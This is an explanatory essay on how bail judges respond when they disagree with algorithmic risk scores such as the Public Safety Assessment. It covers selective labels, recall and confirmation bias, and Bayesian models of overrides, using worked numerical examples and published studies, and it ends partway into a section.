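# Recall bias and confirmation bias when practitioners disagree with an algorithmic risk score

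## Risk scores, overrides and the two biases

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded facts about a person, that estimates the chance of a bad outcome. In many American courts, a judge sees one before deciding whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Physicians, police officers and child protection workers also use risk scores. Practitioners can usually overrule the score. They may do so because a frightening recent case or an opinion formed beforehand has distorted their judgement, or because they know something the score doesn't take into account. Both can lead to the same decision, so a record of decisions alone rarely shows which explanation is right.

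### How a points-based tool works

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a convenient example because its formula is public. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed it from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 American jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which provides guides and training to courts that use the tool. Staff fill it in from records, without interviewing the defendant, using nine facts that include the defendant's age, any pending charge, past convictions and missed court dates. Each fact carries points, which are used to make three separate predictions: whether the defendant will miss a court hearing, whether police will arrest the defendant again before trial, and whether they will make such an arrest for a violent offence.

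*The Public Safety Assessment*, by DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, sets out the weights the tool uses to score the risk of a new arrest. A pending charge adds three points. An earlier sentence to incarceration and being under 23 add two points each, and a past misdemeanour conviction and a past felony conviction add one each. Violent convictions and recent missed hearings add up to two points each. The total runs from 0 to 13, and the tool converts it to a scale from 1 to 6. A man of 30 with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing last year has 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points, which puts him at 4 on the scale. A man of the same age with no record and no pending charge has no points and scores 1. For violent arrests, the tool shows only whether the defendant has a "violence flag".

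Under APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022), courts must present the three results separately, not merged into one number, along with the defendant's result on each of the nine factors. The scores come without a recommendation. Each jurisdiction writes its own grid, the Release Conditions Matrix, which APPR's *How the PSA Works* describes as a local policy matching scores to conditions of release.

Bad outcomes are rare among people classified as low-risk, the tool's lowest category, but the tool cannot rule them out, because people who match on the few facts it records differ in other ways. DeMichele and colleagues checked the PSA against 164,597 Kentucky cases in which the defendant had been released before trial. Police made a new arrest in 3.9 percent of the cases that scored 1 (834 arrests) and in 26.3 percent of those that scored 6. The rate of new violent arrests was 1.0 percent without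 the PSA's violence flag and 3.0 percent with it, but so few defendants had the flag that 1,501 of the 1,826 violent arrests came from the group without it.

None of this means that the tool malfunctioned. A judge would be right to say that unflagged defendants account for most of the violence, and a defence lawyer would be right to reply that 97 percent of flagged defendants had no violent arrest. DeMichele and colleagues also report that if one randomly picks a defendant with a new arrest and a defendant without one, the first has the higher score about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Criminologists call that good, but it leaves plenty of room for a person with more information to do better.

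The same risk category can also correspond to different rates of new charges or arrests in different places. APPR's *PSA Research* reports that in New Jersey, 9 percent of defendants who scored 1 were charged with a new offence, compared with 53 percent of those who scored 6. In Harris County, Texas, 3.6 percent of defendants without the violence flag had a new violent arrest, a higher rate than Kentucky's for defendants with the flag. Differences in policing and record-keeping may explain part of the gap, but a Houston judge would still have some reason to find the absence of a flag less reassuring there than in Kentucky.

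### Overrides, and the outcomes nobody sees

An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation of the tool or, with the PSA, of the local matrix. A harsh override treats someone rated low-risk as dangerous, for instance by detaining them. A lenient override releases someone rated near the top of the scale, or drops conditions that the matrix attaches to a high score.

According to APPR, judges typically see the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence, and the defendant's family ties, housing, work and mental health alongside the PSA. They may also read the arresting officer's report and hear from victims and both lawyers. Facts available to the practitioner but not available to the tool are called private information, and they are the most obvious good reason for an override. The law also requires judges to base their decision on all the evidence, not just the score.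 In a 2018 survey that APPR summarises, 79 percent of judges said the PSA "always" or "often" informed their decisions. Among judges, prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers together, 61 percent said they "often" agreed with the recommendation.

Judges sometimes override a risk score without disputing its prediction. *Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* (Lurie and Mulligan, 2020) cites research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac in which judges were consistently lenient when sentencing defendants aged 23 and under, even though youth strongly predicts rearrest. Those judges may have accepted the forecast but thought that young people deserve a second chance. A judge can also accept the forecast and override it harshly. Two judges who agree that the chance of violence is 2 percent may still disagree about whether that risk is tolerable when the likely victim is the defendant's former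 partner.

Harsh overrides are hard even to count. In Fulton County, Georgia, nearly 40 percent of the people whom the jail held until their cases ended had a low score of 1 or 2 on the scale for missing court, according to the study that APPR summarises. That figure may overstate how often judges overruled the scores, since a defendant can be in jail because he cannot pay the bail a judge has set, and a person with a low score on one scale may have a high score on another.

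A deeper problem, called selective labels, is that outcomes are visible only for some people, and the decision under study determines which ones. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant would skip a hearing only if the judge releases them. Suppose a judge detains a low-scoring man because something in the police report worries her. Because he is in jail, nobody will ever know whether he would have hurt someone or turned up for trial.

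The gap affects researchers first. The Kentucky rates cover only released defendants and leave out more than 75,000 cases in which the defendant stayed in jail. The true rate for all low scorers is higher than 3.9 percent if Kentucky's judges were good at spotting the dangerous people among them, and about the same if the judges detained people more or less at random. The recorded outcomes are consistent with both possibilities. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the underlying problem as using data from the same decision system that one hopes to improve. Statistical methods can fill in the missing outcomes, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that they all depend on assumptions nobody can verify.

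Judges also see a skewed sample of outcomes. When a released defendant commits a violent crime, there is a new case and there may be a news story, but when a released defendant behaves, there is little to notice. No one can observe whether a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so experience never shows a judge that a particular harsh override was a mistake. Even a judge who remembered every case perfectly would therefore be learning from skewed evidence.

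### Recall bias and confirmation bias

Human memory adds another distortion. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances of it come to mind. This shortcut is usually sensible because common things tend to be easy to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an instance memorable. *Availability*, an online essay on Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues in which participants thought that homicide killed more people than suicide. Suicide was twice as common, and the essay suggests that participants may have made this error because people talk more about murders. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman described availability as one of three shortcuts that are economical and usually effective but prone to systematic error.

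Recall bias, as the term applies to risk scores, is the error that this shortcut produces: judging an outcome more likely than the evidence warrants because a recent or vivid instance comes easily to mind. (Psychologists mostly say "availability bias". Epidemiologists use "recall bias" for something else, namely errors in what people report about their own past, as when patients search their memories for a harmful exposure harder than healthy people do.)

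The words "than the evidence warrants" matter because a recent case is also evidence. Suppose a judge has released 200 low-scoring defendants and police have rearrested 8 of them, or 4 percent. She releases another, who attacks a stranger. Her record is now 9 in 201, or about 4.5 percent, so a little more caution is reasonable. If she starts treating low-scoring defendants as if one in five were dangerous, she is giving the attack far more weight than one case warrants.

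Confirmation bias concerns the handling of new evidence. Raymond Nickerson's 1998 review defines it broadly as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour existing beliefs. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making* (Berthet, 2022) adds favouring and recalling evidence that supports those beliefs. Seeking is mostly irrelevant to a risk score, since practitioners receive the score whether or not they look for it. They show confirmation bias here by giving evidence more weight than its quality warrants when it agrees with what they already believe.

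The classic demonstration of confirmation bias is an experiment that Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. They recruited 48 undergraduates, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it, and had each read about two invented studies. One study found that capital punishment deters murder, and the other found that it does not. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after a change in the law, while the other compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty. The experimenters varied which method went with which result from student to student. Students on both sides rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing and better conducted. After reading about both studies, they also reported holding their original opinions more strongly.

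Switching the methods rules out the possibility that one study was simply better than the other. It does not quite prove that the students were unreasonable, because someone with solid grounds for a belief has some reason to suspect a study that contradicts it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be used to work out how much suspicion is justified.

The two biases can work in sequence. Through recall bias, a memorable attack raises a judge's estimate of how dangerous defendants are before she sees a score. Confirmation bias then leads her to discount this defendant's low score because she already believes he is dangerous. Either bias, if large enough, can produce a harsh override on its own.

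Algorithm aversion and automation bias can both look like confirmation bias. Algorithm aversion is distrust of algorithms in general. Automation bias is excessive deference to them, as when a judge follows a low score despite an explicit threat in the file. Unlike confirmation bias, neither depends on what the practitioner already believed about the case. A judge averse to algorithms discounts a low score equally whether she thought the defendant dangerous or harmless, while a judge with confirmation bias discounts it in the first case and welcomes it in the second. Aversion and confirmation bias both predict that practitioners will discount scores that contradict their judgement. To tell the two apart, a study therefore has to include congruent advice, meaning advice that agrees with the judgement the practitioner had formed or would have formed alone.

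### What a vignette experiment can show

Much of the evidence on these biases comes from vignette experiments, in which people judge written cases whose details the researchers vary at random. For a large experiment reported in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) paid 645 online workers to read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and estimate each one's chance of rearrest (or, in one of the four datasets, of return to prison). They randomly chose which workers learned after each answer whether it was right and, in two of the datasets, which workers saw fifteen facts about each defendant instead of five.

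Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, except for what the researchers chose to vary, so any sizeable gap between them is an effect of that difference. In the dataset where only 11 percent of defendants had a new arrest for violence, workers who received feedback classified 83 percent of cases correctly by the end, compared with 60 percent for workers who did not. Answering "no" every time would have been correct in 89 percent of cases. The workers erred by overestimating risk, although the researchers had told them repeatedly how rare rearrest was.

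That result makes recall bias harder to identify. The experiment had not presented these people with a recent tragedy, yet they still overestimated the danger. So a finding that practitioners are harsher than the score does not show that a vivid case influenced them. To show that, a study needs a comparison group that judged the same defendants without the vivid case.

A vignette experiment can show whether a bias is capable of changing decisions. The researcher gives every participant the same defendant with the same low score, and gives a random half of them a report of a violent crime by somebody else on bail. No participant can see the defendant's demeanour or hear from his sister, so private information cannot explain a difference between the halves. This makes the method attractive for studying bias. Its main limitation is that private information is also the best legitimate reason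 for overriding a score, and the experiment cannot measure how often real practitioners have it. The results therefore cannot show what share of the overrides in a working court the bias explains.

People may also respond to hypothetical cases differently from how they act at work. Berthet found that research on bias in medicine and law relies mainly on vignettes, and he lists their doubtful realism as a gap in the field. Lurie and Mulligan criticise studies that replace judges with crowdworkers, people paid small sums for online tasks, who lack a judge's training, professional identity and place in an organisation. They cite research suggesting that professionals heed advice less than other people do, especially advice from machines. They also object that these studies treat bail decisions as forecasting, when a judge may be weighing justice as well, and that using cheap participants in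 place of judges is a poor way to inform policy that puts people in jail.

*Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* is a short position paper without new data, and its objections apply more strongly to some experiments with crowdworkers than to others. Such experiments provide very little evidence about whether a risk score will lower a county's jail population. They may be more suitable for testing whether a vivid story shifts people's estimates of probability, though professional training might still weaken or redirect the effect.

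The most damaging evidence that Lurie and Mulligan cite applies to studies of real judges as well as crowdworkers. In 1975 Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konečni gave judges short written bail cases and found that the defendant's prior record, among other things, swayed their decisions. They then analysed the same judges' decisions in court and found that the judges almost exclusively followed the district attorney's recommendation. Recruiting real judges therefore does not by itself make a vignette realistic. Judges' decisions in court are the better guide to how they behave there, but studying those decisions brings back the problem of selective labels.

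## What a rational practitioner does with a conflicting score

Calling an override biased requires some idea of what an unbiased practitioner would have done with the same score. The usual standard is Bayes' rule. A practitioner who follows it doesn't have to agree with the score, but she should usually move her estimate towards it, by an amount that depends on what she thought beforehand and how reliable the tool is.

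### Updating on a low score

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 30 percent chance of harm corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, use the rule in a form that amounts to:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

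The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the competing hypothesis is true. Suppose a tool gives a low score to 40 percent of defendants who would commit a violent offence if released and 80 percent of those who would not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so a low score halves the odds that a defendant would commit a violent offence if released.

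Two hypothetical judges, Ortiz and Hale, read the same file. Ortiz thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the defendant is harmful. The low score halves his odds, from 0.43 to 0.21, or about 18 percent. Hale starts at 80 percent, or odds of 4, and the score lowers her odds to 2, or about 67 percent. She has given the score the correct weight and still thinks that the defendant will probably hurt someone. For a low score to bring her down to 20 percent, the tool would have to give low scores to only 5 percent of harmful defendants instead of 40 percent.

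Real scores can deserve even less weight. In the Kentucky data on the PSA, about 82 percent of defendants with a new violent arrest had no violence flag, compared with about 94 percent of other defendants. The likelihood ratio for a missing flag is therefore about 0.88, which would lower the estimated risk for Ortiz only from 30 percent to 27 percent. A judge may therefore be right to change an estimate very little when the flag is missing.

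### From an estimate to a decision

An estimate of risk doesn't settle whether to detain someone. That also depends on how bad the two possible mistakes are. Let *p* be the chance of harm, *R* the cost of releasing a harmful defendant and *D* the cost of detaining a harmless one. The expected cost of release is *pR*, and the expected cost of detention is (1 − *p*)*D*. Detention is the less costly choice when *pR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which happens when *p* is above this threshold:

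*p*\* = *D* / (*D* + *R*)

A judge who thinks a harmful release is four times as bad as a needless detention has a threshold of 1 / (1 + 4), or 20 percent. If she thinks it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent.

Medicine has used this kind of reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease, for a physician who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat immediately. Testing makes sense only between them, because outside that range the result isn't worth the risks of the test. A judge can read a risk score with almost no effort, but it too matters only if it could change her decision.

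With a detention threshold of 20 percent, the low score changes Ortiz's decision. He would have detained the defendant at 30 percent but releases him at 18. Hale detains him either way. Any judge with this threshold who starts above 33 percent will override a low score from this tool, even if she fully accepts its accuracy. The override shows that she started with a high estimate, but not whether that estimate was reasonable.

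Values alone can also produce an override, because they affect the threshold. If Ortiz thought a harmful release was nine times as bad as a needless detention, he would detain the defendant even though he still put the risk at 18 percent. Detaining someone over a 2 percent chance of violence makes sense only if the violence would be at least 49 times as bad as jailing a harmless person. A judge may also count the blame she would face if a release went wrong, which lowers her threshold without changing her estimate of the risk.

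### Doubting the tool

So far both judges have known how accurate the tool is, but in practice they may have little idea. Suppose each judge thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the tool is uninformative in their county, perhaps because local records are patchy. Each also thinks that an uninformative tool would give a low score to 60 percent of defendants, regardless of how dangerous they are.

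Averaged over the two possibilities, the chance of a low score is 50 percent for a harmful defendant (halfway between 40 and 60) and 70 percent for a harmless one (halfway between 80 and 60). The likelihood ratio is now 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. Ortiz's estimate falls from 30 to 23 percent and Hale's from 80 to 74 percent. Ortiz has no private information and no bias, but because he reasonably doubts the tool, his estimate stays above the 20 percent threshold and he now detains the defendant too.

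The score also changes what the judges think of the tool. If the tool works, Ortiz expects a low score with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. If it is uninformative, he expects one with probability 0.60. A low score is therefore weak evidence to him that the tool works, and his confidence that it does rises from 50 percent to 0.68 / (0.68 + 0.60), or 53 percent. Hale thinks the defendant is probably harmful, so she expects a working tool to give a low score with probability only 0.48. Her confidence falls to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.60), or 44 percent. Both judges have followed Bayes' rule, and they now disagree about the tool because they disagreed about the defendant.

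*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) bases a model of the news business on this effect. A rational reader who is unsure how good a newspaper is will think better of it when its reports match what she already believed. Newspapers that want a reputation for quality therefore have a reason to slant reports towards their readers' beliefs, even though this may leave everyone worse off. The model predicts less slant when readers get independent evidence about what happened.

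The point about independent evidence also applies to risk tools, even though they don't tailor their scores to please readers. Because Hale detains the defendant, she gets no independent evidence of whether the score was right, and her lower opinion of the tool may go uncorrected.

Practitioners who rate a tool as less reliable after it contradicts them look as if they have confirmation bias, but a perfect Bayesian would also lower their rating. In a study, a drop in ratings therefore suggests bias only if it is larger than a Bayesian's would be.

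Jern and colleagues explain more generally when rational people can revise their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Two people who agree on the likelihood ratio must revise their beliefs in the same direction. They can diverge if the evidence also depends on a third factor and they disagree about that factor. In one of the paper's examples, a high cholesterol result suggests one disease in a patient with low blood sugar and another in a patient with high blood sugar. Two doctors who guess differently about the patient's blood sugar can each become more confident in their own diagnosis.

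For Ortiz and Hale, the third factor is how dangerous the defendant is. It makes their views of the tool diverge, but both lower their estimates of harm. A low score would raise Hale's estimate only in a stranger case, for example if she suspected that the defendant gave a false name and that his clean record belongs to somebody else.

The same reasoning weakens the classic evidence for confirmation bias. Jern and colleagues point out that students in the death penalty experiment may have assumed that experts disagreed with them and that researchers tend to find what experts already believe. A student who assumed this could rationally discount the unwelcome study and become more confident in their original view. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students thought this way, only that the experiment can't rule it out.

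Jern and colleagues then ran an experiment that controlled more of people's assumptions. They told 417 online participants about a patient with one of four invented diseases, two in each of two classes, and showed them how common each disease was. Participants said which class was more likely, saw two contradictory test results and answered again. In one condition, the result against their initial view pointed to a very rare disease and the result in favour pointed to a common one, so Bayes' rule required them to become more confident in that view. The effect can be large. With one set of probabilities that the researchers use as an illustration, a doctor who starts out 65 percent sure of one class should be 82 percent sure of it after two conflicting tests, and a doctor who starts out favouring the other class should become 82 percent sure of that one.

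Participants became more confident only some of the time when Bayes' rule required it. When the experimenters also asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43 percent did so, compared with 22 percent in a control condition where Bayes' rule required no change. Without that question, the most common response was to become less confident, which was a mistake. The study makes it hard to treat growing disagreement as proof of bias, but it gives little reason to assume that a particular judge is reasoning well.

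Doubt about the tool also doesn't justify dismissing every conflicting score. Suppose Hale estimates an 80 percent risk for each of ten defendants in a row, and the tool gives all ten a low score. If she takes her own estimates as sound, her confidence in the tool should fall below 10 percent. But the low scores are also evidence about her estimates, so she should reassess those too. Ten low scores are about ten times as likely if the tool works and only one in ten of those defendants was dangerous as they are if the tool is uninformative. If she had initially given even a one-in-ten chance that her estimates were that inflated, she should now consider this explanation about as likely as a useless tool.

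### What one bad case is worth

One memorable case should change an experienced judge's risk estimate only a little. If she remembers releasing 200 low-rated defendants, 2 of whom went on to hurt someone, her estimate of the risk for such defendants is 1.0 percent. If the next one she releases commits a notorious attack, her estimate should rise to 1.5 percent (3 in 201).

A bigger shift can be rational for a new judge, who has less experience. She might start from the same 1 percent because colleagues told her that rate, but with only as much confidence as 20 cases would justify. That is like having seen 0.2 harms in 20 cases. After one attack, her estimate becomes 1.2 in 21, or 5.7 percent.

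An experienced judge can also have reason to react strongly to a single attack if she thinks the population may be changing. Suppose she believes there is a 5 percent chance that a new drug has recently raised the rate of violence among low-rated defendants from 1 percent to 10 percent. Her overall estimate of the risk is then about 1.5 percent. An attack is ten times as likely if the rate has risen, so one attack raises her probability that it has risen from 5 percent to 34 percent and her estimate of the risk to about 4 percent.

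In both cases the estimate should fall again as harmless cases accumulate. After 30 more releases without incident, the new judge's estimate should be 1.2 in 51, or 2.4 percent. Time passing without new cases shouldn't change the estimate much, and neither should the gruesome details of the attack, unless they reveal something about other defendants. If the details persuade the judge that violence is worse than she had thought, she should lower her threshold rather than change her estimate. She should also give less weight to an attack reported on the news than to one from her own courtroom, because the news rarely covers releases that go well.

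A small change in a judge's beliefs can cause a large jump in detentions. The shift from 1.0 to 1.5 percent multiplies the odds of harm by 1.5. Suppose the judge applies the same multiplier to every low-rated defendant and has a threshold of 2 percent. She will now detain everyone she would previously have put between about 1.3 and 2 percent. If 40 of the next 100 low-rated defendants are in that range, a small and rational change in belief produces 40 extra detentions. If none are, detentions don't rise, and even a biased judge who reacted a bit too strongly might look unaffected. Researchers who want to know how far a judge's beliefs moved have to ask for her estimates or find out how many cases were near her threshold.

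### Facts the tool lacks and facts it has already used

Private information works like any other evidence. Suppose a defendant with a low score has an 11 percent chance of being harmful, and the judge then finds an explicit threat in the police report. If 30 percent of harmful defendants and 3 percent of harmless ones make such threats, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the chance of harm rises to 56 percent. Detaining him is a sensible override, even though the score was accurate for the average person with his record.

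This calculation works only if the score doesn't already reflect some of the information in the threat. Among harmful defendants, those with low scores must be as likely to have made threats as those with high scores, and the same must be true among harmless defendants.

The absence of a threat is also evidence. Among 100 low-rated defendants like this one, about 6 will have made a threat, and the judge should raise her estimate for them to 56 percent. For the other 94, she should lower it from 11 percent to about 8 percent. The average over all 100 is still 11 percent. A judge can therefore use private information to identify which low-rated defendants are dangerous, but not to justify a higher average estimate for the group. If her estimates for the whole group averaged 25 percent, she would need another reason, for instance that selective labels have made the known rate too low.

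A different problem arises when the judge and the tool rely on the same facts. Suppose Ortiz starts at 30 percent, notices that the defendant has a clean record, and sensibly halves the odds, reaching 18 percent. Then he sees a low score that the tool computed from the same clean record. The score adds no new information, so he should stay at 18 percent. If he halves the odds again, he counts the record twice and ends up at just under 10 percent. A judge with a threshold of 10 percent would then make the wrong decision.

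Double counting can also make a judge too harsh. The PSA's score for new arrests already reflects any pending charge, so a judge who rates a defendant's risk above that score "because he has a pending charge" counts the charge twice.

A practitioner who has already read the record carefully should often change her estimate very little, whether the score agrees with her or not. But if she and the tool have used the same facts and still disagree, they must be weighing those facts differently. A formula fitted to hundreds of thousands of cases usually weighs them better, so she should move a long way towards its score. Hale is therefore right to stop at 67 percent only if her initial 80 percent came from evidence that the tool didn't use.

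### Misreading the evidence

Except for those who count the evidence twice, all of these practitioners read it accurately and weigh it correctly. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models an agent who misreads some of the evidence. He starts undecided between two hypotheses and receives a series of signals, each with the same probability, greater than one half, of pointing to the true one. Once he leans towards one hypothesis, he misreads each conflicting signal as a supporting one with a fixed probability, *q*. He reads supporting signals correctly. He is unaware of his misreading and otherwise follows Bayes' rule.

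On average this makes him overconfident, and how much depends on the order in which the signals arrive, which would make no difference to a Bayesian. Suppose signals are right 75 percent of the time, and a judge misreads half of those that conflict with her current view. She thinks she has seen three signs that a defendant is dangerous, followed by two that he isn't, and concludes that there is a 75 percent chance of danger. By Rabin and Schrag's formula, an observer who knew about her bias would say 40 percent. Her second and third signs of danger might really have been signs of harmlessness, but she must have read the two signs of harmlessness correctly, because she misreads only signals that conflict with her view. If the same five signs had come in the opposite order, she would again say 75 percent, but the observer would say 87 percent.

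More evidence doesn't necessarily help. With the same numbers, Rabin and Schrag calculate that the agent has about a 13 percent chance of becoming permanently certain of the wrong hypothesis, even with an unlimited supply of signals. This can happen whenever *q* is high enough that an agent with a false belief perceives more support for it than opposition. If signals are right 75 percent of the time, he would have to misread more than a third of the conflicting ones. The risk is greater when signals are weak. An agent who starts out 60 percent sure of something false, gets signals that are right 55 percent of the time, and misreads a third of the conflicting ones has nearly an 80 percent chance of never correcting that belief.

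These long-run results apply better to general beliefs about which the judge keeps getting evidence, such as how dangerous teenage defendants are or whether the tool is any good. They don't apply directly to a single defendant, since the judge typically gets one assessment of him.

It is also hard to misread a printed "low" as "high". Rabin and Schrag say that the bias depends on ambiguity, and that a teacher is less likely to show it when marking multiple-choice answers than when interpreting an unclear answer. With a risk score, the ambiguity is mostly in how much weight to give it and in the rest of the file. Rabin and Schrag expect similar behavior from a version of their model in which people overlook conflicting evidence rather than misread it, and that version fits risk scores better. Some evidence that people show this bias with unclear signals comes from financial advice, where Agnew,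 Bateman and colleagues found that confirmation bias reinforced the effect of clients' first impressions of advisers.

A judge can also mislead herself by using her own opinion as evidence. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher who reads an unclear exam answer more generously because the student is usually good. That is reasonable, but it is a mistake to then treat the high mark as further proof that the student is good. Lord, Ross and Lepper thought that their students had made the same mistake by using their suspicion of the unwelcome study to strengthen the belief that caused it.

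Jern and colleagues disagree that this is always an error. In their medical example, the ideal reasoner discounts a test result because it conflicts with his diagnosis and then becomes more confident in the diagnosis. He avoids overconfidence because he makes the calculation only once and allows for the small chance that the discounted result was right. Someone who threw out the result entirely would end up too confident.

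Hale could easily make the mistake. Her confidence in the tool fell to 44 percent partly because she already thought the defendant was dangerous. If she now discounts the same low score because she doubts the tool, restores her estimate to 80 percent and marks the tool down again, she is counting her own opinion twice. After ten rounds of this, she would have revised her views as much over one disagreement as she should over ten, with her confidence in the tool below 10 percent and her estimate for the defendant back at about 79 percent.

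### Patterns that separate the explanations

A single response to a low score often isn't enough to tell whether a judge doubts the tool or is biased. The table compares three judges who all start at 80 percent. One trusts the tool, one thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it is uninformative, and one trusts it but ignores half of the low scores because they conflict with her view.

| Judge | Average estimate after a low score | Average estimate after a high score | Average over all scores |
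|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the tool | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Doubts the tool | 74% | 87% | 80% |
| Ignores half of the low scores | 73% | 92% | 83% |

After a low score, the doubtful judge and the biased judge give almost the same answer on average, but their individual answers differ. Doubtful judges would all say about 74 percent, whereas the biased judge would sometimes say 67 percent and sometimes 80 percent. Their averages differ clearly only after congruent advice, which here is a high score.

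The last column gives another test. A Bayesian can't expect a score to raise her estimate on average, because if she did, she should already have raised it. The biased judge's average goes up from 80 to 83 percent just because she consults the tool. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, notes that standard Bayesian assumptions make any predictable polarization irrational, whatever background beliefs people have. This is compatible with what Jern and colleagues found. Two rational people can move apart after a particular piece of evidence, but neither can expect beforehand to become more convinced. (Dorst goes on to reject the standard assumptions and argue that predictable polarization can be rational, so not everyone would accept this test.)

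The averages in the table assume that 80 percent of such defendants really are harmful. If the true figure is lower, low scores will be more common than the judges expect, and even a rational judge's estimates will drift down. A researcher therefore has to know the true rate, or set it in an experiment, before treating a drift as a sign of bias.

The other explanations also predict patterns that a study could look for:

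| Reason for a harsh override | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Doubt about the tool | The practitioner discounts high scores as well as low ones, and discounts both less after seeing good evidence that the tool is accurate. |
| Private information | Overrides follow facts that the tool doesn't use. The practitioner lowers some estimates as well as raising others, and the people she overrides would do more harm than others with the same score. |
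| Values | The practitioner accepts the estimate but still detains. Changing the cost of a mistake changes her decision and leaves her estimate alone. |
| Learning from a bad case | The shift is larger for people with less experience, applies to similar defendants and shrinks as harmless cases accumulate. |
| Facts already counted | The practitioner moves little after either kind of score, but moves more if she hasn't yet seen the facts behind it. |
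| Confirmation bias | The practitioner gives less weight to a conflicting score than to an equally reliable congruent one. Seeing the score before the file leads to a different final estimate from seeing it afterwards. |
| Recall bias | A vivid case raises estimates even for unrelated defendants. The effect is stronger when the story is more memorable and fades with time, even without new cases. |

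The same judge can show several of these patterns, and some are much easier to observe than others. An experimenter can vary the order of the documents or the vividness of a story, but can't observe how much harm detained defendants would have done, because outcomes are known only for defendants who were released (the selective labels problem).

The source of the prior belief also matters when testing for confirmation bias, because people who already disagree may differ in other ways that affect how they read evidence. Rabin and Schrag therefore prefer a 1983 experiment in which John Darley and Paget Gross created the difference in belief themselves. They led some of their 70 undergraduates to think that a nine-year-old girl came from a well-off family and others to think that she came from a poor one. Among students who saw nothing more, the first group put her reading at grade level 4.29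 and the second at 3.90. Among those who also watched a video of her answering questions, with mixed success, the estimates were 4.67 and 3.71. The same video widened the gap from 0.39 to 0.96 of a grade. An equivalent study of risk scores would randomly give judges a reassuring or an alarming account of the same defendant, then show some a low score and others a high one.

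## Bail judges after a violent arrest in an unrelated case

If recall bias affects bail decisions, court records should show judges becoming harsher towards unrelated defendants after a vivid case, then returning to normal. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) looked for this pattern in a large mid-Atlantic US city and also measured how good the judges' overrides were in general. The detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper. The study was published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, with the same main result in its abstract.

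### The court and its tool

The city has given its bail judges risk scores since the mid-2000s. The study covers 37,855 bail hearings before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool is based on points, like the PSA, and gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. Unlike the PSA, it comes with a recommendation. The recommendation is detention for a 6 on the new-arrest scale and release for any lower score, sometimes with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

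Angelova and colleagues use "low-risk" for the 84 percent of defendants whom the algorithm recommends releasing, a much broader group than the tool's lowest category. Judges detained 12 percent of them anyway, and released 54 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining. Harsh overrides still outnumbered lenient ones, 3,784 to 3,142, because the low-risk group is so large. Some harsh overrides may be unintended, since the study counts defendants as detained if they stay in jail because they can't pay bail.

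The judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The hearing took place by video, typically lasted less than five minutes and almost never involved a prosecutor. Angelova and colleagues obtained the same reports, so they could see much of the private information that court records normally leave out. The reports give the defendant's race, address and charges in detail. A pretrial officer can also note aggravating factors, such as a threat to a witness, and recommend an override. Officers recommended one in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always in favour of detention.

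By law, judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest, which also limits their reasons for overriding the score. They can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, so a fair test of their predictions has to allow for this disagreement.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so being strict or lenient doesn't help or hurt a judge. Suppose a judge releases 84.5 percent of her defendants. The algorithm would reach that rate by releasing everyone with a new-arrest score of 5 or less. If the judge follows its ranking, she releases the same people and has the same misconduct rate. If she replaces some of them with people with higher scores, her misconduct rate will be lower than the algorithm's when she chooses well and higher when she chooses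 badly.

Judges jailed some of the people the algorithm would have released, so the data don't show what those people would have done if released, a problem called selective labels. The researchers solved this by using the court's rota. The court sits day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so defendants are assigned to judges almost at random. The judges therefore see similar defendants on average, but some release just over 70 percent of them and others more than 95 percent.

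For each possible cutoff on the risk score, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against the share of defendants they released. They then extended each line to a release rate of 100 percent, where no outcomes would be missing. For defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the line reaches a misconduct rate of 13.8 percent, with a standard error (SE) of 0.8. The standard error measures how far off an estimate could be by chance, and the true value is usually within two standard errors of the estimate. A judge who releases 84.5 percent of defendants with a misconduct rate of 17 percent is therefore about 3 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

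This method assumes that the line continues in the same direction up to a release rate of 100 percent, which is fairly safe at low scores, where many judges already release nearly everyone. Without the random assignment and the line, the researchers could learn very little from the data. The share of judges who are worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from zero, if they assumed the worst about every detained defendant, to 98 percent, if they assumed the best.

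### How good the overrides were

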